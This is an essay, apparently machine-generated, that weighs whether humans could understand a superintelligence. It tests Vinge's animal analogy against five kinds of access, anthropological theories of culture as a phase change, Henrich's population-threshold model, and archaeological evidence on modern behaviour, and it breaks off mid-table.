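# Whether a less capable mind can understand the outlook of a more capable one

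## The argument from animals to people to machines

A mind's outlook is what it believes, wants and values, together with the concepts it uses to think about them. Other animals appear to have no grasp of human science, law or morality. Some writers suggest that we would understand a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task, roughly as well as a dog or a goldfish understands us. Critics reply that people, unlike dogs and goldfish, have language and can reason about things far outside their own lives. The two sides disagree partly about facts (what happened to our ancestors and what machines are like) and partly about what "understand" means.

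### Vinge's essay

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, did much to shape the modern form of the argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he argued that minds more intelligent than humans would soon cause a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Such minds might come from artificial intelligence, large computer networks, close coupling of people to computers, or biology. He called the change the Singularity, a point past which our existing models stop working, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

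Vinge's argument starts from how fast different creatures solve problems. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Some birds are born with longer beaks, for example, and if the beaks serve them badly, those birds leave fewer young. In Vinge's phrase, the world "acts as its own simulator". People can run the trial in their heads instead. They can picture a bridge, see that it would fall, and not build it. This lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Superhuman minds would run such simulations much faster still, and Vinge concluded that they would open a regime as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals.

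By itself, this argument is about speed, and it isn't obvious why a slower mind would be unable to understand a faster one. A chess player who thinks a hundred times faster than her opponent will usually win, but she can still explain her moves to him afterwards.

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind run faster. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. An hour for them is about 114 years for the prisoner, who, he argued, would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to release. Five years later, in *Singularity*, a message to an email list, Vinge (1998) put uploads (human minds copied into software) in the same class. He wrote that sped-up uploads would look superhuman from outside but would not become much greater within themselves.

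Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean something more than a human-level mind running faster. He found it hard to describe, so he gave the example of a dog's mind running at many times its normal speed. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asked, plainly expecting the answer no. He added that a dog's mind "cleverly rewired" and then run fast might be different, so he thought the obstacle was how the mind is organised.

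The two halves of the essay are not quite consistent. When Vinge compares people with animals, the human advantage he names is speed, and the step beyond us is more speed. That describes weak superhumanity, whose thoughts we could presumably follow if someone played them back slowly. The dog example requires a change in what a mind can think at all. One can read such a change into the first passage, since running trials in the head differs from running them in the world. But then the factor of thousands is only a result of that change, and the essay gives little idea of what the next change of organisation would be, beyond suggesting minds that can merge, copy parts of themselves and communicate at very high bandwidth.

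Vinge nonetheless drew the strong conclusion. In *Singular Visionary*, Kelly's (1995) interview with him for *Wired*, he said that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point" and gave the rise of humans within the animal kingdom as the closest analogy.

### The argument in steps

Vinge never set the argument out as a list, and he had less to say about law than the second step below. But something like this seems to be what people have in mind when they compare us with apes or goldfish:

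1. The passage from ape to human was a break, a change that earlier trends in animal minds would not have led one to expect.
2. Because of that break, no other animal can grasp human aims, laws and ethics.
3. Minds more capable than ours would lie beyond a break of the same kind.
4. So we could not grasp their outlook.

Fossils, tools and experiments with animals can bear on steps 1 and 2. Step 3 is a forecast, and it depends mostly on the words "of the same kind". Two enormous breaks could affect understanding in different ways. Suppose the human break was the acquisition of a general language. A later break might give some machine a vast memory and a thousand simultaneous lines of thought, but we would still have the language.

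Hal Finney raised a problem with the "because" in step 2 in an email discussion of Vinge's ideas among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Insects do not understand people, but they probably do not understand anything, in our sense of the word. Their failure therefore cannot show what happens when a creature that does understand things tries to understand a greater mind. The same objection applies less strongly to dogs and chimpanzees, which have more complex minds than insects. The examples that make the gap look most hopeless are therefore the least relevant to our case.

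The four steps rest on an unstated assumption that capability forms a single ladder, on which each creature can understand those on lower rungs and none of those above. In the same email discussion, Vinge guessed that the coming change would be on the order of the difference between "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)" and a human. He was joking, but a chimpanzee and a goldfish are very different, and which of them we resemble is irrelevant only if the ladder assumption is true.

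Both parts of the assumption are open to doubt. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) reports the view of the AI researcher Jakub Pachocki, who calls advanced AI an "alien mind" but denies that a single scale can compare it with human intelligence. A system can exceed people on some dimensions and merely differ from them on others. If he is right, knowing that a mind is more capable than ours does not settle whether we could understand it. We would also need to know in which respects it is more capable, and whether those respects make a mind hard to follow. The other part, that only the more capable mind can understand the less capable one, is doubtful because dogs understand their owners to some extent.

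### Five kinds of access

Step 4 treats "grasp" as the name of one thing. A trip to the vet shows at least five.

Predictive access is the ability to forecast what another mind will do, or what will result from it. A dog that hides under the table when its owner fetches the travel crate has quite good predictive access to the owner.

Checking access is the ability to confirm that another mind's claim or result is right. When a vet pulls a thorn out of a dog's paw, the dog can check the result by putting weight on the paw and feeling that the pain has gone. The dog can't check whether a vaccination worked, because a protected dog feels the same as an unprotected one.

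Conceptual access is the ability to grasp the ideas that another mind thinks with. For example, a dog's owner knows, at least roughly, what immunity is, but as far as anyone can tell, no dog has ever understood the idea.

Experiential access is knowing what it is like to be another mind. The dog does not know what it is like to worry about a test result in a waiting room, and its owner does not know what the room smells like to the dog.

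Evaluative access is seeing why another mind's values count as reasons for that mind. The owner holds the dog still because she thinks five bad minutes are worth years of health. To have evaluative access, the dog would need to see why someone who cared about it would do that, but it would not need to agree. Someone who eats pork can see why a neighbour's faith gives the neighbour a reason to refuse pork.

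In practice, one of these can occur without another. The dog predicts the trip to the vet without any idea of medicine, and the owner understands vaccination but may still be wrong about whether the dog will bite. So "we could not grasp their outlook" makes five different claims, and the comparison with animals supports some of them much better than others.

Animals are evidence against the argument if it means that we could forecast nothing about a superintelligence. Finney pointed out that butterflies avoid large creatures, including people, some of whom would indeed have tried to catch them. Fleas, ants and cockroaches have long done well around humans. Their behaviour fits the few facts about us that matter to them, and Finney thought that we might draw some simple conclusions about far greater minds in the same way. Such conclusions would give us limited protection, since a cockroach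 that runs from footsteps has no defence against poisoned bait.

Whether we could check a superintelligence's results will vary from one result to the next, as it did with the thorn and the vaccine. The experiential claim may well be true, but it has little to do with capability. The owner at the vet's is more capable than her dog, yet she has no more access to its experience than it has to hers, and explaining this doesn't require a break in the history of minds.

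That leaves concepts and values, where the argument is most interesting. Vinge's dog is an example about concepts. He was less absolute about values than his talk of the unknowable suggests. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly different text of the same essay, Vinge (1993) called the new era too different for the classical frame of good and evil, but expected that "certain notions of ethics would apply".

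### Finding an idea and being taught it

Conceptual access can mean being able to discover an idea alone or being able to learn it from a teacher. Very few people could have invented calculus, but a great many teenagers learn it.

Pierucci and colleagues draw a line of this sort for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The first possibility they consider is that there are research directions that make sense but that existing scientific communities would be unlikely to come up with, which other researchers have called an "alien space of science". Once somebody states such an idea, people can test it and use it. The second, stronger possibility is that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers might find where in the model such a distinction sits, measure when it is active and learn what happens when they alter it. They could then make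 some predictions, but still be unable to say what it distinguishes. Pierucci and colleagues argue that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions could pick out, but they leave it to experiments to show whether trained models use any that people lack. Even if models do, people might be able to learn the concepts they lack today.

Whether people could understand a more capable machine may depend on how much help counts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contrasts "alien concepts", which a machine uses and people cannot comprehend, with the conjecture that people could understand them given time, good explanations and memory aids. DragonGod's post on the online forum LessWrong, *why do people think humans are stupid*, raises a stricter question. As one commenter restated it, the question is whether an AI could think a thought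 that no human could understand "not in a billion years, not ever". The commenter did not know the answer and thought it mattered little in practice, because a machine powerful enough to destroy us would be just as dangerous if we could follow its thoughts. That is a fair point about danger, but it does not help answer whether we could understand such a machine's aims.

Vinge describes a dog that has a thousand years but no teacher, so his example is about unaided discovery. The dog would presumably fail with a teacher too, since people have trained dogs for thousands of years without getting one to understand immunity. But a human child isolated for a thousand years would probably not discover immunity either, though the same child could learn about it in an afternoon at school. The example by itself therefore doesn't show whether we would be more like the dog or the child in relation to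 a superintelligence.

"We" is also ambiguous, since it can mean one person or a community. Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the discussion among Finney and colleagues, mentioned the common remark that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. Boeing's engineers can still build them because each understands a part and relies on colleagues for the rest. A community of people can therefore have conceptual access that none of its members has, whereas adding dogs to a pack doesn't bring it any closer to understanding immunology. It is hard to see how a group could divide up evaluative access in the same way, because a thousand specialists might each confirm one piece of a machine's reasoning without any of them seeing why the whole thing was worth doing.

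### The milder claim of 1998

The most sustained early criticism of Vinge came in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate. Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. Vinge noticed that these critics mostly disputed his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind.

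Vinge replied by defending a weaker position, that superhuman intelligence looked like a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". "Less understandable" is a matter of degree, and the claim is now about progress, whereas before it was about everything past a certain point. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that the new wording was hard to object to. That is largely because it commits Vinge to so little. Step 4 does not follow from it, since someone could accept the new wording and still think that people would predict much of what a superintelligence did, check many of its results and learn most of its ideas from a patient explanation.

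Vinge also conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He described a superhuman consistent with that view, whose self-aware part might be no deeper than a person but received extraordinarily good intuitions from an enormous unconscious apparatus. Such a creature might puzzle us the way a gifted person's hunches do.

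Yet he said in the same reply that his intuition still favoured the strong version. In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world afterwards was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". Nearly twenty years after the essay, in Education Futures' *The Singularity and schools*, he was still speaking of "vast and unknowable change". He seems to have believed the stronger claim but been prepared to argue only for the milder one.

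*Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) recounts a 2008 conversation in which Vinge said that a goldfish could not understand the interview itself. Vinge also recalled an objection from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who told him in 1982 that he agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec intended to "ride that curve" and expected to follow what was happening the whole way. Vinge granted that the unintelligibility might be a moot point if people became smarter along the way. But those people would no longer be the less capable minds, so Moravec's answer does not apply to anyone who stayed as they were.

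## What it would mean for culture to be a phase change

Moravec disliked the word "singularity" because he expected a curve he could follow all the way up. Step 1 of the argument from animals assumes, by contrast, that the trend in animal minds broke when our ancestors became human. People who believe in this break often compare it to water boiling or freezing. Physicists understand boiling well, so we can ask which of its features the origin of culture would have to share.

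### What happens when water boils

A phase change is a shift to a new regime when some quantity passes a threshold. Physicists describe it with a control quantity, which an experimenter varies, and an order parameter, which measures which regime the material is in. For boiling water, these can be temperature and density. As water warms from 20 °C to 99 °C at sea level, its density falls by about 4 per cent. Between 99 °C and 101 °C it falls by a factor of about 1,600. The molecules are the same and obey the same laws, but they are arranged differently.

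Some phase changes involve no jump. Iron stops being magnetic above 770 °C. As it cools through that temperature, the magnetisation within each small region grows continuously from zero, so iron just below the threshold is only slightly magnetic, even though the threshold is exact.

To call culture a phase change in this sense, we need a control quantity that changed over time, such as brain size, accuracy of imitation or the number of people in contact. We also need a measure of culture that responded to it, and some reason to think that a small change in that quantity near a threshold had a very large effect. A large difference between apes and people is not enough. A natural measure is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique improved over generations until no one could invent them alone.

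Boiling can look sudden or gradual, depending on what it is plotted against. A graph of the share of water that has become steam against temperature jumps from none to all at 100 °C. But turning boiling water into steam takes more than five times as much heat as warming it from freezing point to boiling point. A graph against the heat supplied therefore shows the share of steam climbing steadily, with the water part liquid and part steam for most of the process.

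Water can also become a gas without boiling. Above about 218 atmospheres it has no boiling point. An engineer can compress water beyond that pressure, heat it past 374 °C and then release the pressure, and the liquid will become a gas without any abrupt change. Two states can therefore differ enormously even if the change from one to the other was continuous.

### Kroeber's new plane

The American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917) gave the classic statement that culture was a break of this kind in *The Superorganic*. Many scholars of his day explained the achievements of nations by inherited racial ability, and he wanted to show that heredity could not explain them. Birds gained flight by turning their forelimbs into wings, and lost whatever use those limbs had for grasping, whereas people gained it by inventing the aeroplane, with no change to their bodies. A mammal species that moves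 to the Arctic evolves thick fur, but people who move there build houses, and their babies are still born without fur.

He also argued from simultaneous discovery. Darwin and Wallace both discovered natural selection, three botanists independently rediscovered Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900, and a few hours between two filings decided the rights to the telephone. If individual genius set the course of knowledge, these would be astonishing coincidences. Kroeber inferred that a civilisation brings certain discoveries within reach, and that some able person then makes them. He thought a hundred Aristotles among cave dwellers would have done less for science than a dozen plodders in the twentieth century.

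He concluded that civilisation is a level of its own, with its own causes, and called its beginning "a leap to another plane". He compared it to the first appearance of life, and to water that expands degree by degree but stays water until it turns to steam. Such a "saltation" (a jump) breaks no laws of physics, but it produces something with new properties.

Kroeber was less definite than his image suggests. In the same passage he referred to the "gradually manifesting" beginnings of civilisation, a phrase that fits poorly with an instantaneous change. He named no control quantity, and said only that the first carriers of culture stood above the gorilla in general mental faculty and well below the Neanderthals. He claimed that culture follows its own laws, but he could not state one and admitted that the processes at work in civilisation were almost unknown.

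In *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* (1917), Kroeber's colleague Edward Sapir suspected that Kroeber's essay came from irritation with people who held up the exact sciences as a model to students of culture. If so, it is curious that Kroeber took his most memorable image from physics. The geographer James Duncan complained in 1980 that such theories turn culture into an entity above human beings that responds mysteriously to its own laws.

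Kroeber granted that beavers build better than some human societies do. But any human being can learn to saw boards, lay stone and raise an iron frame, while ten thousand generations of instruction would not make a beaver into a carpenter. He compared a person to a tablet that can take countless different inscriptions. In the terms of the previous section, he thought the break gave us conceptual access through teaching. This makes it harder to argue for a second break of the same kind, because we would already have what the first one gave us. But Kroeber had only human inscriptions in mind, so his examples can't show that the tablet would take any inscription at all.

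### Teilhard de Chardin and Huxley

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1955), a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, used the same image in *The Phenomenon of Man* for a different change, the arrival of reflection, by which he meant a consciousness's power to know that it knows. He wrote that by the end of the Tertiary, the geological period before the Ice Ages, the "psychical temperature" of life had been rising for more than 500 million years and had reached boiling point in the apes. Then "some further calories were added", and thought appeared, although almost nothing in the organs changed. He also compared the change to moving up a cone, where each slice is smaller than the last until one more tiny step reduces it to a point.

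Teilhard called this "discontinuity in continuity" and insisted that our ancestors crossed the threshold "at a single stride". He argued that we need not ask when a child becomes a thinking being, because the child gets there through a continuous series of states. But each stage in the history of a species is a different individual, who must either have reached reflection or not.

This holds only if reflection is all or nothing, which is the point in dispute. If a child can be partly reflective at two, an adult of some extinct species could have been too. Teilhard's boiling comparison doesn't help him much either, because the "further calories" amount to several times all the heat added before them. He also made the claim hard to test, since he thought that the first thinking beings might have looked no different from their parents and that scientists could say nothing about the step itself.

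Teilhard also allowed for a second threshold. In a diagram for *The Phyletic Structure of the Human Group*, he marked a lower critical point, where individuals began to reflect, and a "conjectural" upper one of collective reflection. Humanity would cross the upper threshold together, unlike the break Vinge worried about, in which other minds would leave us behind.

In his introduction to the English translation of *The Phenomenon of Man*, the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley recalled that as early as 1913 he had thought of biological and human evolution as two phases of one process, separated by a "critical point" after which the evolving material had radically different properties. He called the human phase "psychosocial" evolution. Unlike Kroeber, he described a property that one can check. Animal lineages mostly split and stay apart, which is why there are thousands of bird species.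 Human groups also diverge, but then they migrate, intermarry and borrow from one another, so their populations and cultures merge again.

Huxley also came closest to naming a control quantity. Explaining Teilhard's view of history, he wrote that the "psychosocial temperature" rises as people become more numerous and communicate better. He meant the temperature as a metaphor, but we can count people and the contacts between them.

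### Geertz's objection

In *The Growth of Culture and the Evolution of Mind* (1962, reprinted in *The Interpretation of Cultures*), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz attacked what he called the "critical point" theory, which held that a small change in the brain produced an animal that could learn, teach and generalise in ways its parents could not. Culture began with that animal and then grew on its own, with no further effect on the body. Geertz found the theory in a later textbook by Kroeber and in the work of another anthropologist, Leslie White. They compared the change to water freezing and to an aeroplane leaving the runway.

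If they were right, our ancestors' brains should have finished growing before culture started, but the fossils suggested otherwise. The australopithecines, small-brained relatives of ours who walked upright, had brains of about 500 cubic centimetres, a third the size of ours, yet from the evidence Geertz had, they appeared to have made simple tools. Archaeologists have since revised who made which tools and when, but Geertz's argument depended on the order of events, and most of the brain's growth came after the first toolmaking.

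Geertz proposed that culture and the brain had each driven the other's development. Toolmaking takes a skilled hand and some foresight, so in a population that depended on tools, natural selection would favour bigger forebrains. Individuals with bigger forebrains could then make better tools and organise themselves in more complicated ways, which favoured further growth. Geertz concluded that the human brain is partly a product of culture. He thought it can hardly function without culture, so someone who grew up with none would not be a gifted ape who had missed an education.

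He also argued that whether a change looks sudden depends on the unit of time. A biologist who checked on growing children only once every ten years would miss adolescence and think that adulthood arrived suddenly. Comparing living people with living chimpanzees has the same problem, because every intermediate species is extinct. We talk and chimpanzees don't, but we can't tell from this whether speech came in one step or many.

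Geertz's evidence counts heavily against the idea that all of culture followed from a single change in the brain, but much less against a threshold. Many phase changes work through the sort of feedback he described. In cooling iron, for example, each atom that lines up with its neighbours makes the others likelier to line up too. The feedback between tools and brains could likewise have been weak for a very long time and then become strong. Geertz's own account ends with something like a new regime. He wrote that once *Homo sapiens* had spread over most of the world, biological evolution in our line slowed greatly while culture went on accelerating.

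If the change was gradual, Kroeber has to give up the idea of a sudden leap, but his claim that culture works differently from heredity can stay almost unchanged. Techniques pass between people who aren't related, adults can pick them up, and traditions that separated can merge again. None of this had to begin on a particular day. Similarly, inflation exists only where there is money, yet nobody could name the day shells became money. Duncan's objection to treating culture as a thing above people applies whether culture arose quickly or slowly.

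This weakens the argument about understanding less than it seems to. A chimpanzee is no closer to understanding contract law because the change took three million years. But gradual change does mean that parents and children could understand one another at every stage. The gap we now see between chimpanzees and humans exists because the creatures in between died out.

### A threshold that nobody would notice

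A change can be gradual from one generation to the next and still have a sharp threshold. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) built a model in which this happens. Replying to a critic, Henrich (2006) explained that "skill" in the model includes knowledge.

Imagine a group of N people who all try to copy the best net-maker among them. Most do worse than she does. A typical copy falls short of hers by an amount α (alpha), which is large when the skill is hard to learn. The copies also vary, by an amount β (beta), because people misremember, guess and experiment, and occasionally somebody ends up with a better net than the original. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The next generation then copies its own best net-maker. The average skill of the group changes in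 each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the curve.

With α = 7 and β = 1, the average pupil ends up 6.42 units below the teacher (7 minus 0.577). The best of N pupils beats the average pupil by about ln N units. If ln N is more than 6.42, the best pupil surpasses the teacher on average, and the skill improves over time. If it is less, the skill decays. The threshold is a group of about 616 people.

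| People in the group | Change in average skill per generation | Change after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −0.72 | −72 |
| 600 | −0.03 | −2.6 |
| 650 | +0.05 | +5.4 |
| 1,200 | +0.67 | +67 |

The rate of change passes smoothly through zero at a group size of 616, and every doubling of the group raises the rate by 0.69. A visitor who spent a year with a group of 600 and another with a group of 650 would notice no difference, because the smaller group needs about 39 generations, close to a thousand years, to lose one unit of skill. But if both groups stay the same size for long enough, the smaller one loses the craft and the larger one keeps improving it. Group size is the control quantity, the long-run level of skill is the order parameter, and the threshold is exact. Both Kroeber and Geertz would therefore be right, Kroeber about the outcome and Geertz about the centuries it took.

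The threshold is very sensitive to how well people copy. If α rises from 7 to 8, the break-even group grows from 616 to about 1,670. If α doubles from 7 to 14, the group needs roughly 675,000 members, far more than any ape community has. Henrich's model is about human groups, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests how gradually improving imitation might have moved our ancestors from repeatedly losing techniques to accumulating them.

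Henrich designed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while the Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At one site, Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and the bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Meanwhile, the stone tools became somewhat finer. The model allows for both the loss and the improvement, because a group can be too small to sustain a hard skill but large enough to improve an easy one. With 300 people and β = 1, a skill with α = 6 improves while one with α = 7 decays.

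If the human break was like this, it gives little support to the claim that we cannot understand other minds. Henrich assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities. The group of 300 loses its nets because too few people are trying to copy them, and any of its children could learn the craft from a good teacher in the larger group. The threshold separates societies that can build up and keep such knowledge from societies that cannot, and people on both sides of it have the same kind of mind.

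### The dispute over the model

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) criticized both the model and its use. They objected mainly to the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. They argued that field studies suggest children in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people copied only their parents, or copied whatever was most common, larger groups did no better. When people copied at random, group size mattered only within a certain range.

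They also doubted that a group which gets worse at a craft must switch to an easier one. Its members could practise more, trade with neighbours or put up with catching fewer fish.

On Tasmania, Vaesen and colleagues replied that bone points are the only kind of artefact the islanders are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside a rival explanation, such as the risk of food running short, and only two of them found that population size mattered.

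Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the field studies describe two stages, in which children learn from their parents and then switch when they see someone better. Henrich's paper had already covered such a mixture. If people copy the best performer only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole rate of change is multiplied by p. With p at one fifth, a group of 1,200 gains 0.13 units per generation instead of 0.67, but the break-even point is still 616. The threshold disappears only if nobody copies the best performer.

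Henrich and colleagues also objected to the failed tests. They argued that the theory depends on how many people share information, which a census of one village or tribe may measure poorly if its members are in constant contact with their neighbours. They pointed to laboratory experiments in which a group's size and connectedness affected how much skill it accumulated. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

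The reply is convincing on parental copying, since a little copying of better performers is enough to bring the threshold back. It is less convincing on the failed tests. A census may well miss the relevant number, but unless somebody measures contact between groups independently, a defender of the theory can explain away any negative result. Tasmania, the case that inspired the model, now looks like weak support for it.

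Some of the other models that Henrich and colleagues cite in their defence show only that larger populations keep more separate traits, because they lose fewer to chance. This supports an effect of population size, but it doesn't by itself imply a threshold. Culture could increase with population at every size, with no point at which decay turns into growth.

### Growth modes and the smooth curve

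Economists have run into the same problem over a much longer period. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate about Vinge, found that three modes of steady growth fitted estimates of total human production over two million years well. Production doubled about every 200,000 years or more in the hunting mode, about every 900 years in the farming mode, and in less than two decades in the industrial mode. Each mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that another mode might begin within a century or so, with doubling times measured in days.

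Michael Kremer, another economist, had already described much the same history without dividing it into modes. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) he assumed that more people have more ideas, that everyone can use an idea once somebody has it, and that better technology lets the land feed more people. The percentage growth rate then rises in proportion to the population, so if one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. Kremer found that this fitted estimates of world population for most of the past million years, until growth slowed in the later twentieth century. He also compared lands that rising seas had separated. When Europeans reconnected them, the larger lands had more advanced technology, with Eurasia and Africa together first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

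A curve like Kremer's has no breaks, but it can easily seem to. Anyone who sampled it once every thousand years could mistake it for a nearly flat line followed by a nearly vertical one, as Geertz's biologist did. It is hard to tell from the figures whether growth came in a series of modes or along one accelerating curve, because for most of prehistory they are rough guesses at widely spaced dates, and both patterns can fit them fairly well.

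Anyone who claims that there was a discontinuity has to specify what they are measuring, over what period and against which earlier trend. A forecaster at the end of the Ice Age who knew the growth rate of the hunting economy and assumed it would stay the same would have been astonished by the next ten thousand years. A second forecaster, who had noticed that growth speeds up as population rises, would have been much less surprised. Whether farming was a discontinuity therefore depends partly on which trend one takes as the baseline.

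Both economists measured people or what people produce, which can change enormously while minds stay much the same. Farming and industry, the two accelerations that follow hunting in Hanson's series, happened to people whose inborn abilities, so far as anyone can tell, were like ours. A baby born to hunters at the end of the Ice Age and brought up in a modern city would presumably learn to read, and could study law.

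## What archaeology and animal studies show about the human break

Archaeologists disagree about how long humans have been born with the abilities they have today. Our ancestors' brains had reached their present size by at least 130,000 years ago, but for a long time afterwards they left few of the things we associate with minds like ours, such as pictures, jewellery and fishing gear. If a late change in the brain explains the delay, that change would be the break in step 1 of the argument from animals, and we could date it.

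### Klein's mutation

MIT OpenCourseWare's student handout *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006) prints extracts from two papers from 2000 that took opposite sides on this question. In one, the archaeologist Richard Klein argued that fully modern behaviour appeared only 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, first in Africa. He proposed that a genetic mutation caused it by reorganising the brain without enlarging it.

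*Suddenly Smarter* (Stanford Magazine, 2002) presents Klein's evidence for general readers. People camped in caves on South Africa's southern coast from about 120,000 to 60,000 years ago. They made good stone knives, kept fires and buried their dead. But they hunted docile eland and mostly avoided dangerous buffalo, seldom made bone tools, did not fish, and left no undisputed art. The people who moved into the same caves about 20,000 years ago hunted buffalo, made bone tools, fished and left art. Klein placed the change in East Africa, where people at Enkapune Ya Muto, a site in Kenya, were making beads from ostrich eggshell about 40,000 years ago.

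He also compared two migrations. Around 100,000 years ago, people who looked like us moved into the Middle East during a warm spell and withdrew when it turned cold. When people left Africa again some 60,000 years later, they spread across Europe, and the Neanderthals disappeared within a few thousand years.

Klein knew of older finds that seemed to contradict him. A site in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had produced barbed bone harpoons about 90,000 years old, and Blombos Cave in South Africa had pieces of red ochre, an iron-rich pigment, with cross-hatching scratched into them 77,000 years ago. He replied that the harpoons were less worn than the animal bones around them, so they might have slipped down from a younger layer. He added that a few fine objects could be the work of "an occasional premodern Leonardo", and asked why there were so few of them if people had been capable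 of such things for so long.

Klein admitted that nobody could test his mutation hypothesis directly, because fossils do not preserve the brain's wiring. But he said that numerous modern-looking artefacts securely dated to well before 45,000 years ago would count against it, as would evidence of a sudden change in population that could have set off the new behaviour.

### The revolution that wasn't

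The other paper was *The revolution that wasn't*, by the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks. They searched the African Middle Stone Age record for the usual signs of modern behaviour, including blades, bone tools, specialised hunting, long-distance trade, pigment and decoration, and found many of them tens of thousands of years before Klein's date. These signs appeared at sites far apart in space and time, as if people had assembled the package piece by piece and later carried it out of Africa.

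McBrearty and Brooks blamed the idea of a revolution on a Eurocentric reading of the evidence. The change looks abrupt in Europe because the people who brought the new tools came from somewhere else. The charge doesn't really fit Klein, who worked in South Africa and placed the origin of modern behaviour in Africa. But migration may also explain abrupt changes outside Europe. *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue* (2025) describes a cave on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi where human activity changed markedly by about 40,000 years ago. Earlier humans of an unknown kind once lived on the island, so an abrupt change in the record there could reflect the arrival of new people rather than a change in anyone's brain.

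Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will updated the argument in *The revolution that still isn't* (2023), which they discuss in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition*. They reviewed the African record region by region and found that innovations appear in one region, last for a while and vanish, with long periods when little changes. They found no threshold at which all the innovations appear together, and no steady build-up like the one McBrearty and Brooks described. Scerri and Will think people with similar mental abilities expressed them differently depending on how many people there were and how well their groups were connected. On this view, the population took many thousands of years to become large and connected enough for improvements to keep accumulating, much as in Henrich's model.

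Klein's date is also hard to reconcile with the genetic evidence. Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues argued in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago* (2025) that the earliest major split among the ancestors of living people happened about 135,000 years ago. Every population on both sides of that split has language, and the simplest explanation is that the capacity for it existed before the split. A later mutation could have spread between the populations through intermarriage, but it would have had to reach everybody.

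In 2002, Stanford Magazine's *Red All Over* presented a genetic study as support for Klein's theory. Researchers in Germany had compared a language-related gene in people with its counterparts in chimpanzees and mice. Geneticists later found the human variant in Neanderthals too, according to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*. The variant must therefore be much older than 50,000 years, unless it passed between our ancestors and the Neanderthals.

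### Finds since 2025 and the burst that remains

Recent discoveries have mostly gone against Klein. Nature Asia's *Earliest known rock art from Indonesia* (2026) reports hand stencils in caves on Sulawesi that are at least 67,800 years old, so people were making pictures thousands of kilometres from Africa nearly 18,000 years before his earliest date. *Direct evidence for poison use on microlithic arrowheads in Southern Africa* (2026) describes plant poison on stone arrowheads from about 60,000 years ago. *60,000-Year-Old Animal Proteins Mixed With Ocher Identified in South Africa* (Saraceni, 2026) reports a pigment mixture of about the same age.

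A more contentious claim involves *Homo naledi*, a relative of ours with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. *An initial report of circa 241,000- to 335,000-year-old rock engravings* (Berger, Hawks and colleagues, 2025) links *naledi* to marks on the walls of a South African cave. If this is right, engraving did not require a large brain. But the age comes from the fossils in the cave, and nobody has dated the marks, so a later visitor could have made them.

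The shift from the Middle to the Later Stone Age in southern Africa also looks slow, though it once seemed to mark the arrival of modern minds. News.at's *Kulturrevolution der Steinzeitmenschen Südafrikas ohne großen Sprung* describes a study of 2,779 stone artefacts from the Umhlatuzana rock shelter. People there used old and new techniques side by side for a long time, and other sites in the region changed at different dates.

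*An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) gives the best overview of the dates. It lists 103 Palaeolithic innovations, from the stone hammer to the fish hook, with the date when each became a regular part of the archaeological record. The following counts group the list by date into periods of very unequal length.

| Years ago | Innovations that first became regular |
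|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 2 million | 11 |
| 2 million to 600,000 | 7 |
| 600,000 to 400,000 | 7 |
| 400,000 to 300,000 | 11 |
| 300,000 to 200,000 | 4 |
| 200,000 to 100,000 | 11 |
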